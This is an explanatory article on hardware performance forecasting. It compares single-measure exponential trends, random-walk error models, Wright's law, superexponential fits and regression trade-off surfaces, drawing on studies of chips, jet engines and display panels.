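# Forecasting several hardware performance measures together

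## What hardware forecasts measure and how exponential trends work

Hardware forecasting uses data on past chips and computers to estimate how well future ones will perform and when they will reach the market. Forecasters track measures, which are numerical properties of a product such as its operations per second, data capacity, power draw and price. The best-known hardware forecast is Moore's law, usually stated today as a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Mollick (2006) describes how chip makers came to build their production schedules around it. Moore's law covers only one measure, but people who design or buy chips consider several. Forecasters disagree about whether one exponential trend can describe all of them at once, and about what to use if it can't.

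### What Moore counted

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a single piece of silicon carrying many electronic components, mainly transistors, which work as tiny switches. Gordon Moore directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor in 1965 and later co-founded Intel. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) counted components per chip only for the kind of chip with the lowest manufacturing cost per component.

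Moore started from the cost per component. Adding components to a simple chip lowers this cost because the expense of the silicon and package is spread over more of them. Past some point, though, a larger circuit is so likely to contain a ruinous defect that the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per circuit. That number had been roughly doubling each year, and Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975. He noted that smaller circuits could run faster for the same power per unit of area, but his forecast did not cover speed.

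Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, lowered the rate to a doubling about every two years, starting around the end of the decade. He also changed the definition of what he was counting. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, points out that the 1975 curve follows the most complex chips available, not the cheapest per component. Mollick notes that the graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968 because Moore could find none from those years that came close to the limit he had in mind.

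Tuomi lists how the name was then extended to the processing power of a chip, the power of whole computers and the price of computing, each supposedly doubling (or, for price, halving) every 18 months. Moore said he never gave that figure. By his account, a colleague at Intel got it by combining the two-year rule with the rise in clock frequency, the number of cycles a processor completes per second. Clock frequency largely stopped rising in the 2000s. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, instead traces the 18 months to memory chips. From the mid-1970s, manufacturers released a new generation every three years with four times the capacity of the last.

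These versions of Moore's law can diverge widely. Intel's 1989, 1990 and 1991 releases of its 486 processor ran 20 million, 27 million and 41 million instructions per second, respectively. Mollick reports that all three had the same number of transistors, which is what Moore counted.

### The arithmetic of steady doubling

A measure grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year. If x(0) is its value at the start and t is the number of years since, then

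x(t) = x(0) · exp(gt),

where g is the growth rate. The doubling time T is the time after which exp(gT) equals 2, so T = ln 2 / g, or about 0.693 divided by g. A doubling every two years means g is about 0.347, which works out to 41% a year. The formula also covers measures that fall. Flamm describes a long period in which the silicon area per transistor halved every three years while the cost of processing a given area of silicon stayed roughly flat. The cost of a transistor then halves every three years too, so g is about −0.231 and the yearly fall is 21%.

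Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln x(t) = ln x(0) + gt, a straight line with slope g. Forecasters therefore plot these trends on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios (the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000). A straight line on such a chart means a constant growth rate, as Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) explains. Moore used a logarithmic axis for his 1965 graph and extended the line.

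Small differences in doubling time turn into large ones quickly:

| Doubling time | Growth rate g | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.693 | 100% | 1,024-fold |
| 18 months | 0.462 | 59% | about 100-fold |
| 2 years | 0.347 | 41% | 32-fold |
| 3 years | 0.231 | 26% | about 10-fold |

Tuomi calculates that after four decades, a quantity that doubles every year will be about 100 million times larger than one that doubles every three years. Choosing the wrong version of Moore's law therefore leads to a very large error over that period.

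When one quantity is the product of several others, its continuous growth rate is the sum of theirs. In 1975, Moore used this to break his own trend into factors. He estimated that between 1959 and 1975 the area of the most complex chips had grown 20-fold and finer lines had raised the density of components 32-fold. Together these explain a 640-fold increase, but doubling every year would give about 65,000-fold. He attributed the remaining factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", mostly better ways of packing components together. Over 16 years, the three factors correspond to continuous annual growth rates of 0.187, 0.217 and 0.288, which sum to 0.692, almost exactly a doubling every year.

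Moore thought the cleverness was nearly used up and could contribute at most another factor of four. Without it, the remaining rates sum to 0.404, which means doubling about every 1.7 years, close to the two years he announced. Tuomi objects that Moore got the factor of 100 as a remainder after assuming a chip with 64,000 components, although the chip he cited stored 16,384 bits and sits near 32,000 components on his graph. Using 32,000 would cut the remainder to about 50. This objection weakens the numbers more than the method. A smooth trend can combine parts that grow at different rates, and the forecast depends on which parts will last.

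### Why there is no single best chip

Even when two chips have the same price and power draw, which one is better can depend on the job. In an invented example, chip A performs 100 trillion operations per second and can move 1 terabyte of data per second between processor and memory, a rate called memory bandwidth. Chip B performs 60 trillion operations per second and can move 2 terabytes per second. If each chip computes and moves data at the same time, whichever takes longer sets the running time. A job with 6,000 trillion operations and 10 terabytes of data then takes chip A 60 seconds and chip B 100 seconds. A job with 600 trillion operations and 100 terabytes of data takes chip A 100 seconds and chip B 50 seconds.

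A chip C with 50 trillion operations and 0.9 terabytes per second is worse than chip A for any job because it is lower on both measures. The frontier is the set of best combinations of measures available at a given date, which here includes chips A and B but not chip C.

Chip D has 75 trillion operations and 1.4 terabytes. Neither A nor B beats it on both measures, but a point halfway between them, at 80 trillion operations and 1.5 terabytes, does. D is therefore on the frontier only if the forecaster excludes such blends of real products. Data envelopment analysis, which uses linear programming to draw frontiers, usually includes them.

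Designers have limited silicon area, power and money, so improving one measure tends to worsen another. Going from chip A to chip B means giving up 40 trillion operations per second for one more terabyte per second of bandwidth, which is a trade-off along the frontier. Technical progress moves the frontier outward, so that combinations nobody could build last year become possible. A forecaster who tracks only speed can't tell trade-offs from progress, because a new speed record might reflect better technology or a chip whose designers cared less about bandwidth.

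*Predicting U.S. Jet Fighter Aircraft Introductions from 1944 to 1982* (Inman, Anderson and Harmon, 2006) compared two ways of forecasting when a new fighter jet would first fly, using four measures of performance. The F-5E flew several years earlier than either method implied. Its designers had achieved good results on those measures by sacrificing range, which was the shortest of any aircraft in the comparison. The plane looked ahead of its time partly because range was not one of the four measures.

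It also matters which products go into the trend. Yue (1992), in *Data Envelopment Analysis and Commercial Bank Performance*, explains the difference with banks. A curve fitted by ordinary regression describes average behaviour, because weak performers pull on it as much as strong ones do, while a frontier rests on the best performers in the data. (Statisticians can add constraints that push a regression towards the frontier, so the line between the two is less sharp than it sounds.)

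The gap between average and best hardware can be very large. Tuomi reports that when Moore plotted Intel's 1977 and 1978 chips against his limit, most fell below it by a factor of ten to a thousand. Lim, Runde and Anderson (2013), in *Applying Technology Forecasting to New Product Development Target Setting of LCD Panels*, examined 389 liquid-crystal display panels and found that only 88 were state of the art on release. Another panel, or a combination of panels, already surpassed each of the rest. There is no reason to expect the average panel and the best one to improve at the same rate, so forecasters should specify which one they are predicting.

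### Forecasting a level and forecasting a date

A level forecast is an estimate of the value a measure will have reached by a given date, and a date forecast is an estimate of when a product that meets given specifications will appear. For one measure on an exponential trend, both come from the same equation, solved for different unknowns. The time needed to reach a target value x* is t = ln(x*/x(0)) / g, where x(0) is today's value and g is the exponential growth rate. If the fastest chip performs 100 trillion operations per second today and speed doubles every two years, the record will be about 566 trillion in five years and will pass 1,000 trillion after about 6.6 years. An error of a factor of two in the level is equivalent to an error of one doubling time in the date.

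With several measures, the two questions are no longer interchangeable. Suppose record speed starts at 100 trillion operations per second and doubles every two years, while record bandwidth starts at 2 terabytes per second and doubles every four. The speed curve reaches 400 trillion operations per second in four years, and the bandwidth curve reaches 8 terabytes per second in eight. A single chip with both might take more than eight years to reach the market, because today's two records belong to different chips.

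A level forecast has a similar problem, since there is no single answer to what a chip will look like in five years. Lim and colleagues estimated that display panels improved by 17% a year. They first applied that rate to both the size and the pixel count of a 2012 panel, so 41 inches and 2.7 million pixels became 90 inches and 5.9 million pixels in 2017. They then calculated other combinations that would be equally advanced in 2017, which a designer could choose from. A 57-inch panel with 4.4 million pixels should have a contrast ratio (how much brighter the screen's white is than its black) of about 11,300. With 10.9 million pixels at the same size, the expected ratio drops to about 6,700.

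Date forecasts go wrong when a product is good at something the forecaster left out. The display method predicted that one 70-inch Samsung panel would come out in mid-2007, but it came out in 2012. Samsung had built it for outdoor signs, where reliability matters a great deal, and the method did not include reliability among its measures.

### Testing a forecast against what came later

A close fit to past data is weak evidence that a method can predict anything. Tuomi fitted an exponential to the transistor counts of Intel processors from 1971 to 2000, and the curve came within about 18% of the count for the Pentium 4, the last chip in the series. But the Pentium 4 was one of the points used to fit the curve, and it carried heavy weight in the fit. Tuomi says the error would have been larger if the curve had been fitted to the earlier chips alone.

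The remedy is a hold-out test, in which the forecaster picks a cut-off date, fits the method only to data from before it, and compares the predictions with what came later. Lim and colleagues put their cut-off at 2007 and predicted the release dates of panels from 2008 to 2012. The average error was 1.9 years, which at 17% improvement a year corresponds to an error of roughly a third in performance. 76 panels came out later than predicted and only 9 earlier, because progress slowed after the cut-off and a method that extends a past rate cannot predict a slowdown.

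Hindsight can still affect a test like this. Lim and colleagues tried a range of settings and chose among them partly by how accurate they were on the later panels, so those panels had already shaped the method they were supposed to test. The 1.9 years therefore probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. Inman and colleagues had a similar problem when they set their cut-off for fighter jets at 1960. They had to leave out a scoring method in which experts decide how much each measure matters, because any expert they could ask already knew which aircraft came later.

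### Three ways to handle several measures

A single-curve forecast extends the past trend of one measure and ignores the others, so forecasting a whole chip takes a separate curve for each measure. The regression approach instead uses a trade-off surface, one equation that links a product's measures to each other and to its release date. In the frontier approach, the forecaster keeps only the best products from each date, estimates how fast the boundary they form is moving outward, and projects that movement forward.

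The approaches differ mainly in whether they assume that all measures improve at the same rate or that each improves at its own. They also differ in whether they treat the trade-off between speed and bandwidth as fixed or as varying between products and over time. A regression uses data from mediocre products, while a frontier method discards it.

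## The case for a separate exponential for each measure

Fitting a separate exponential curve to each measure takes only one number per year, and the numbers can come from different products, so a forecaster doesn't need chips whose makers published every specification. Each measure keeps its own growth rate, and nobody has to decide how much speed a gain in bandwidth is worth. Researchers have also tested such curves on dozens of technologies, including memory chips and milk, and worked out how large the errors tend to be.

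### A random walk with drift

The traditional way to extend an exponential trend is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of all the past values. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, start from the latest value instead. Their model is

ln x(t) = ln x(t − 1) + μ + n(t),

where x(t) is the value in year t, μ is the drift and n(t) is a random shock. The drift is the average yearly change in the logarithm, so it does the same job as the growth rate g in a plain exponential. The shocks follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation K, called the volatility, which measures how widely the yearly changes scatter around the drift. Farmer and Lafond worked with unit costs, so an improving technology has a negative drift. The same equations apply to a rising measure such as speed.

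After an unusually good year, a forecaster who fits a line expects the next value to fall back towards it. In a random walk with drift, the gain is permanent and growth continues from the new level. Shocks therefore accumulate, and forecasts become less certain further ahead, even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly. Farmer and Lafond report that the random walk was more accurate on average, especially over short horizons.

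Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) encountered the weakness of the fitted line when they forecast the cost of solar electricity in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. Costs had risen in the last few years of their data, but their forecast began with a sharp drop in its first year because it started on the trend line instead of at the latest price.

To estimate the drift, a forecaster subtracts the first logarithm from the last and divides by m, the number of yearly changes. The values in between cancel out and affect only the estimate of volatility. The central forecast for τ years ahead is the latest logarithm plus τ times the drift. Farmer and Lafond's estimates for four kinds of hardware, with solar panels for comparison, are:

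| Cost series | Years of data | Drift per year | Time for cost to halve | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | −0.50 | 1.4 years | 0.24 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 37 | −0.45 | 1.5 years | 0.38 |
| Hard disks | 20 | −0.58 | 1.2 years | 0.32 |
| Laser diodes | 13 | −0.36 | 1.9 years | 0.29 |
| Solar panels | 34 | −0.10 | 6.9 years | 0.15 |

When records are short, these estimates are sensitive to each year of data. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reuses the laser diode data with one year fewer and estimates a drift of −0.29, which lengthens the halving time from 1.9 years to 2.4.

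### How forecast errors grow

A random-walk forecast can miss for two reasons. Future shocks accumulate, which adds K²τ to the expected squared error in the logarithm. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, with a variance of K²/m, and the forecaster multiplies that mistake by τ, which adds K²τ²/m. Since the volatility is itself an estimate from m changes, Farmer and Lafond include a further factor, giving an expected squared error of

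K² · (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m).

When the forecast horizon is as long as the record, the two sources of error contribute equally. At longer horizons, most of the error comes from uncertainty about the drift.

Farmer and Lafond tested this by hindcasting, a series of hold-out tests with different cut-off dates. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall. For each of the remaining 53, they estimated drift and volatility from six consecutive years of costs (five yearly changes) and forecast the cost in every later year on record. They then moved the window along and did the same again. This gave 8,212 possible forecasts, 6,391 of them for horizons of 20 years or less. They divided each error by the estimated volatility so that they could pool erratic series such as memory chips with steady ones such as milk.

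The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond explain the gap with autocorrelation, a tendency for a good year to follow another good year. In the amended model, the change in year t is μ + v(t) + θv(t − 1), where v is the new shock and θ is the share of last year's shock that carries over. The expected squared error becomes

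K² · (m − 1)/(m − 3) · A*/(1 + θ²),

where A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m).

Setting θ to zero gives the first formula. With θ at 0.63, predicted and actual errors agreed well at almost every horizon up to 20 years. For long records and long horizons, Lafond and colleagues approximate the correction by multiplying the squared error by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). At θ = 0.63 this factor is 1.9, close to the missing factor of two.

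But Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to match the same errors it is supposed to explain. When they estimated θ for each technology and averaged, they got only about 0.25, which is too low to account for the errors. They concede that a single θ for all technologies is probably wrong. The correction is best read as an empirical allowance for everything the simple model misses. That may include progress that comes in jumps, which *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) found for electronic components.

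The choice of technologies also helped the method. Farmer and Lafond used the full record to decide which ones were improving, something a forecaster at the time couldn't have done. This excluded nuclear electricity, which became more expensive.

Still, the test supports the central assumption that a technology's drift is fairly stable. Forecast errors shrank as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the window from 4 yearly changes to 16, the longest for which they show results in detail. If drifts changed quickly, adding older data would have made the forecasts worse. At horizons beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slower than forecast, but few of the series were long enough to test forecasts that far ahead.

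### A worked forecast

Suppose the speed of the fastest chip has had a drift of 0.35 a year and a volatility of 0.2 over ten yearly changes. The central forecast for five years from now is growth by a factor of exp(0.35 × 5), or about 5.8.

To calculate the typical error, we start with τ + τ²/m, which is 5 + 25/10 = 7.5. Multiplying by 9/7 to account for the uncertain volatility gives 9.64. The square root of that is 3.1, and multiplying by 0.2 gives a typical error of 0.62 in the logarithm. This is a factor of about 1.9 either way, or growth between 3.1-fold and 10.7-fold. With the autocorrelation correction at θ = 0.63, the typical error rises to 0.81, a factor of 2.2, and the range widens to between 2.6-fold and 12.9-fold. At a drift of 0.35 a year, an error of 0.81 means the chip arrives about 2.3 years early or late.

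The actual error can exceed the typical error, so a 95% range needs a larger multiple of the typical error. Farmer and Lafond take that multiple from Student's t-distribution because the volatility is an estimate. In this example, the range runs from about 1.2-fold to 29-fold growth, so a plan that depends on 5.8-fold growth would be risky. The formulas with autocorrelation are only approximate for records this short.

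The same drift and volatility give these typical errors over other horizons, with the correction included:

| Years ahead | Central forecast | Typical error, 10 yearly changes | Typical error, 30 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4-fold | factor of 1.3 | factor of 1.2 |
| 5 | 5.8-fold | factor of 2.2 | factor of 1.9 |
| 10 | 33-fold | factor of 3.8 | factor of 2.8 |

Tripling the record helps little at one year and a lot at ten, because only the error in the drift shrinks with more data.

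A volatility of 0.2 is optimistic for something that improves this fast. Across the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that volatility rises with the rate of improvement, roughly as 0.02 plus 0.76 times the size of the drift. A drift of 0.35 would imply a volatility of about 0.29 and a typical five-year error of a factor of 3.2. They know of no prior reason to expect this pattern, but it makes forecasts for computer hardware much less certain than forecasts for chemicals or household appliances.

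The obvious alternative is to ask experts, and the curves have done well against them. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared forecasts of energy technology costs, made in various past years, with the costs observed in 2019. The models' central forecasts were closer than the experts', and their ranges included the actual cost more often. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models. A forecaster who estimates the error with a formula is less likely to be overconfident than one who relies on judgement.

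All of this evidence concerns costs. Farmer and Lafond chose unit cost because they had data on it and could compare it across technologies. Applying the same error formula to bandwidth or power draw assumes that those measures behave like costs, which is plausible for hardware, but their hindcasts don't test it. Cost series also don't show changes in the product. Nagy and colleagues note that a transistor in a modern chip may perform quite differently from a discrete transistor from decades ago.

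### Time or cumulative production

Moore's law makes progress a function of time alone. It seems odd that a technology should improve on schedule no matter how much of it anyone makes, and Wright's law offers an alternative. Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacturing in 1936, proposed that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. In logarithms,

ln(cost) = constant + ω · ln(cumulative production),

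with ω negative. Lafond and colleagues estimate ω at −0.849 for transistors, so each doubling of the total number ever made cuts the cost by about 44%. A common explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

Lafond and colleagues compared the two laws on 51 of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, again with six-year windows. They gave Wright's law a considerable advantage by supplying the true future production figures, which a real forecaster would have to predict. Even so, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate. The errors of the two laws usually had the same sign and a similar size.

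Wright's law and Moore's law give similar trends because cumulative production has itself grown roughly exponentially. If the logarithm of cumulative production rises by r each year, Wright's law implies that the logarithm of cost changes by ω · r each year, which is Moore's law with a drift of ω · r. For transistors, r is 0.582, so the implied drift is −0.494, against a measured −0.498. Yearly production can vary a good deal, but a running total smooths out the variation, so cumulative production grows at a fairly steady rate. Wright's law leaves slightly less unexplained noise than Moore's law for transistors (0.226 against 0.240) and slightly more for hard disks (0.364 against 0.314).

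Nagy and colleagues had reached much the same result earlier with 62 technologies and fitted trend lines. They compared Moore's law, Wright's law and three variants that use annual production, cumulative production with a one-year lag, or both. Their measure of error, the square root of the absolute error in the logarithm, grew by 0.024 to 0.028 a year under every law. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's close behind. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between laws, so knowing the technology helps a forecaster more than picking the right law.

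They also tried a sixth law that used both time and cumulative production. It fitted the past well but gave such large and erratic errors on later data that they dropped it from the comparison. With records of 10 to 39 years, an extra variable can easily make forecasts worse. This is an argument for fitting a separate curve to each measure, since any method that links several measures has more to estimate from the same short history.

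The choice between the two laws matters when production is about to change course. If a government doubles its orders, Wright's law implies faster progress, but Moore's law doesn't. Lafond and colleagues caution that the correlation between production and cost is well established but the causal link is not. Part of the correlation may arise because lower prices lead people to buy more.

### When the growth rate itself rises

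Some of the same researchers have produced evidence against the plain exponential. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) examines the record-setting values in six long series that Koh and Magee compiled in 2006. Three of the series cover data storage per unit of volume, the bandwidth of communication cables and calculations per second, and the other three cover the same measures per dollar. Five of the six start in the nineteenth century and run from punch cards and mechanical calculators to modern hardware.

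Nagy and colleagues fitted the curve

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ),

which becomes an ordinary exponential as λ approaches zero. When λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by a fixed amount every year. It was negative by a statistically significant margin in all six series, so they rejected the exponential in every case.

They could not say what should replace it. Taken literally, their curve reaches infinite performance at a finite date, which is physically impossible, and the date was too uncertain to mean much. They also tried two exponentials joined at a break, and a curve whose growth rate rises exponentially. A score that penalises extra parameters slightly favoured the joined exponentials in five of the six series, but the margins were too small to be conclusive. All the curves run close together through the historical data and then diverge widely.

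How much this matters depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. If an invented measure now doubles every two years and λ is −0.05, its doubling time shrinks by about 0.035 years each year. After five years the measure has grown 6.1-fold, against 5.7-fold for a steady exponential, a difference smaller than the errors calculated above. After 20 years it has grown about 5,000-fold instead of 1,024-fold. The formula breaks down after 58 years, when the doubling time reaches zero.

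The objection therefore doesn't rule out a five-year forecast, provided the forecaster estimates the drift from recent decades rather than a whole century, which would average in the slow early growth. Farmer and Lafond suggest that an exponential may be a reasonable approximation only over spans of 50 years or less. The objection is more serious for long-range forecasts. Farmer and Lafond's error formula assumes a constant drift, so the ranges it gives for distant dates are too narrow if the drift changes.

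It isn't clear whether a long-range forecaster should predict faster or slower progress than a steady exponential. The six information technology series suggest that steady exponentials will be too slow, and Meng and colleagues found that every method they tested underestimated progress in almost all of their energy technologies. But Farmer and Lafond's longest hindcasts overestimated it, and the six series include little or no data from after processor clock frequencies stalled. Nagy and colleagues fitted their curves to past data without testing them on later data, and they warn that such fits may not predict future performance. The evidence is good enough to reject a constant growth rate over a century, but it doesn't justify building acceleration into a forecast for the next decade.

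The modelling work continues, and Lafond (2025), in *Forecasting technological progress*, reviews a decade of it and sets out a research agenda.

### Which levels can occur together

Suppose a forecaster has good curves for speed and bandwidth, and each measure has an even chance of beating its central forecast. If the errors are independent, the chance that both measures beat their forecasts is one in four. For four measures, it is one in sixteen. If better manufacturing improves every measure at once, the chance is closer to one in two. Separate curves can't show which of these figures is right. When Farmer and Lafond calculate the probability that one technology will become cheaper than another, they assume that the two are independent.

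A forecaster could estimate the correlation between two measures from past yearly changes, but that would give only the chance that both records reach certain levels, possibly in different products. For example, the series that Nagy and colleagues used include storage per cubic centimetre and storage per dollar. Even perfect forecasts of both would not show whether anyone will sell storage that compact at that price.

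Ratios such as storage per dollar partly solve this, since a manufacturer can't set a record by doubling the capacity and tripling the price. But a ratio fixes in advance how much of a gain in one measure offsets a loss in the other. Twice the capacity at twice the price counts as no progress, even if nobody could previously buy a device that large. Storage per dollar also doesn't include access speed or power draw. To find out what combinations a future product could offer, a forecaster needs data on how the measures have varied together within individual products.

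## The case for a trade-off surface fitted by regression

A trade-off surface shows which measures can occur together because the forecaster fits it to whole products, each with a date and a full set of measures. The idea grew out of military budgeting. Around 1970, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, found that the accuracy of cost and schedule estimates for new weapons depended partly on how much technical advance a programme demanded, but they had only expert opinion to judge how large that advance was. In *Measuring Technological Change*, Alexander and Nelson (1972) looked for an objective measure and tried it on aircraft turbine engines.

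### An equation for the date

Engine makers usually judged a new engine by plotting one number against time, such as its pressure ratio (how strongly it compresses the incoming air). But the right pressure ratio depends on what the engine is for, so the points scattered widely around the trend. Alexander and Nelson put the date on the left of the equation instead:

date = a + b1·x1 + b2·x2 + ... + bn·xn

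Here x1 to xn are the product's measures, often as logarithms, and a is a constant. Regression finds the coefficients b1 to bn that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual dates. All combinations of measures with the same predicted date lie on one flat surface, and later dates correspond to parallel surfaces further out.

Each coefficient is the number of years of progress that one unit of its measure is worth when the other measures stay the same. Take an invented equation for chips:

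date = 2022 + 1.2·S + 1.6·B − 0.8·P

S is the number of doublings of speed above 100 trillion operations per second, B the number of doublings of bandwidth above 1 terabyte per second, and P the number of doublings of power draw above 200 watts. A chip with 400 trillion operations per second, 2 terabytes per second and 400 watts has S = 2, B = 1 and P = 1, so its predicted date is 2022 + 2.4 + 1.6 − 0.8 = 2025.2. If it went on sale at the start of 2024, it arrived 1.2 years before its predicted date. Halving the chip's speed would make the predicted date 1.2 years earlier. To offset that, the designer would need 0.75 more doublings of bandwidth, or 3.4 terabytes per second instead of 2.

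The coefficient of 1.2 is the doubling time of speed in years only if designers hold bandwidth and power constant. If speed and bandwidth rise in step at constant power, each takes 2.8 years to double. If s, b and p are the number of times speed, bandwidth and power double per year, the equation requires only that 1.2s + 1.6b − 0.8p = 1. The measures can therefore improve at different rates, and those rates can change, as long as the weighted sum rises steadily. This is a much weaker assumption than a common exponential for every measure.

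### Forty-seven engines

Alexander and Nelson collected 47 American engines from the early 1940s to the late 1960s, counting each engine once. They dated most of them by the endurance test, normally 150 hours long, that an engine had to pass before the military would install it in production aircraft. Their preferred equation gives the date in quarters of a year, counted from late 1942:

date = −1187.5 + 156 ln(temperature) + 18.8 ln(thrust) − 26.5 ln(weight) − 20.6 ln(fuel use) + 11.7 ln(dynamic pressure) + 13.0·(turboprop)

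Temperature is that of the gas entering the turbine, on a scale that starts at absolute zero. Fuel use is per pound of thrust, and dynamic pressure reflects how fast the engine can fly through dense air. The last term is 1 for engines that drive a propeller or shaft and 0 for the rest. Converted into years, with 95% ranges calculated from the published t statistics, the coefficients mean:

| Change in one measure | Years of progress | 95% range |
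|---|---|---|
| Temperature up 10% | 3.7 | 2.9 to 4.5 |
| Thrust up 10% | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.7 |
| Weight down 10% | 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Fuel use down 10% | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| Dynamic pressure up 10% | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

Any statistics program produces such ranges, which is a large part of the method's appeal. *Technical efficiency estimation with multiple inputs and multiple outputs using regression analysis* also lists goodness-of-fit statistics as an advantage of regression. The engine equation explained 90% of the variance in the dates, with a standard error of 9.6 quarters, or 2.4 years. About a third of engines should therefore miss their predicted date by more than 2.4 years. Alexander and Nelson considered this too coarse to tell similar engines apart. The error for a new engine would probably be larger, because they chose this equation after trying many combinations of measures and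 several types of equation on the same data.

Regression also made it possible to test the assumptions. Splitting the engines into an earlier and a later half showed no clear difference between the two surfaces, though splitting them into thirds gave weak evidence of faster progress at the end. The two largest manufacturers, General Electric and Pratt & Whitney, had a surface of the same shape as their competitors' but were about two years ahead. Nine of ten upgraded engines had advanced more slowly than the trend for new ones, as expected, since much of an upgraded engine's design is already fixed.

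A separate equation for 28 Soviet engines was less precise, with a standard error of 14.8 quarters. Comparing the two countries on either equation showed an early Soviet lead that disappeared in the early 1950s. Alexander and Nelson noted that the temperature coefficient was 273 in the Soviet equation and 156 in the American one, and suggested that the two countries' designers had emphasised different things. The Soviet coefficients for thrust and weight are also larger, by almost the same factor of about 1.75. On these estimates, the trade-offs among the three measures were nearly identical, and the same improvement took Soviet designers longer. The Soviet estimates are too uncertain to tell which interpretation is right.

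Other researchers took up the method. Nelson and Timson (1974), in *Relating Technology to Acquisition Costs*, added an engine's predicted date to equations for its cost and got better estimates than from the usual variables alone. Bongers and Torres (2014), in *Measuring technological trends*, regressed the first-flight dates of fighter jets on their characteristics. They estimated that American jets were about two years ahead of Soviet and Russian ones on average, and the F-22 about 20 years ahead.

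### Other shapes for the surface

A surface that is flat in logarithms keeps percentage trade-offs constant. In the American engine equation, an engine that is 10% heavier needs 14% more thrust to count as equally advanced, whatever its size and whether it dates from 1945 or 1965. Lim and Anderson (2016), in *Technology Trajectory Mapping Using Data Envelopment Analysis*, object that such a surface can't represent changing trade-offs.

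Dodson and Graver proposed a curved surface in 1969. As Greer (1988) explains in *A Method for Estimating and Controlling the Cost of Extending Technology*, they treated recently completed products as the state of the art and fitted an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, to the products' performance measures. The curve implies diminishing returns, so each further gain in one measure requires giving up more of the others.

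Chips A (100 trillion operations and 1 terabyte per second) and B (60 trillion and 2) from the earlier example show how much the choice of shape matters. On a straight line between them, another terabyte per second always costs 40 trillion operations. The ellipse through the same two points, centred on zero, is

(speed / 110)² + (bandwidth / 2.38)² = 1.

On the ellipse, each extra terabyte of bandwidth means giving up about 21 trillion operations near chip A and 71 trillion near chip B. Chip D, with 75 trillion operations and 1.4 terabytes, falls 6% short of the line but 10% short of the ellipse. Two products are too few to show which shape is right, and real samples are often not much better. Dodson recommended the ellipsoid only when every measure approaches a finite upper limit, and a plane otherwise. In 1970 he fitted a plane with four coefficients to just seven rocket motors completed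 between 1951 and 1955. Motors from 1957 to 1961 lay increasingly far above it, so distance from the plane did reflect progress.

Lim and Anderson criticize the ellipsoid because the forecaster chooses its shape before looking at the data and because the model has no measure of time. It can show that a new motor is 20% beyond the old surface, but the forecaster needs another model to estimate when anyone will build it.

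Joseph Martino, a forecasting researcher who worked with data on fighter jets, compared regression with a scoring model, in which experts weight the measures and the forecaster combines them into a single score and tracks it over time. Because the experts set the trade-offs, the forecaster doesn't have to estimate them from data, so the scoring model needs fewer products than regression does. It can also handle many more measures. According to Inman and colleagues, Martino found the two methods about equally good and slightly preferred the scoring model because it could include more information. However, its results are sensitive to the experts' weights, and the importance of each measure in fighter design changed over the decades.

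Danner's 2006 dissertation, *A Formulation of Multidimensional Growth Models for the Assessment and Forecast*, added both time and upper limits. A growth curve for one measure links its level to the date and flattens as the measure nears its limit. Danner combined such curves with the trade-offs among measures to get one surface that links them all to time. This method needs little data, but the forecaster has to know the limits. These are hard to specify for a chip's speed or memory bandwidth, because a new design can get around a limit that applied to the old one. A more basic problem, identified by Lim and Anderson, is that the model requires the measures to be statistically independent. In a complex product they usually advance together, so the surface may include combinations that nobody can build.

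### When measures rise together

Regression has its own problem when measures advance together, which statisticians call collinearity. Suppose speed and bandwidth both doubled every two years in every chip in the sample. An equation that adds two years to the predicted date for each doubling of speed and none for bandwidth would fit perfectly. So would one that adds two years per doubling of bandwidth and none for speed, or one that adds a year per doubling of each. All three predict the same date for a chip that continues the pattern. For a chip with two more doublings of speed but the same bandwidth, the first predicts a date four years later, the second the same date, and the third a date two years later. The data can't show which equation is right because speed and bandwidth always rise together in the sample.

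Real measures are never perfectly correlated, but strong correlation still makes the regression coefficients imprecise. With two measures whose correlation is r, the standard error of each coefficient is 1/√(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. A correlation of 0.95 makes it 3.2 times as large, and 0.99 makes it 7.1 times as large. Data on more products would reduce the error, but hardware forecasters are limited to the products that already exist.

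Martino had 17 measures for 26 fighter jets and used only four, partly because the others were too closely correlated. Some of the coefficients on those four still changed when Inman and colleagues refitted the equation to the 19 jets that flew before 1960. The value of an extra Mach number (one multiple of the speed of sound) rose from 5.4 years of progress to 6.9, and that of an extra mile of missile range rose from 0.18 years to 0.34. The standard error of the 0.34 figure is 0.10, so chance could account for much of that change. The value of an extra flying hour between failures stayed at 4.0 years.

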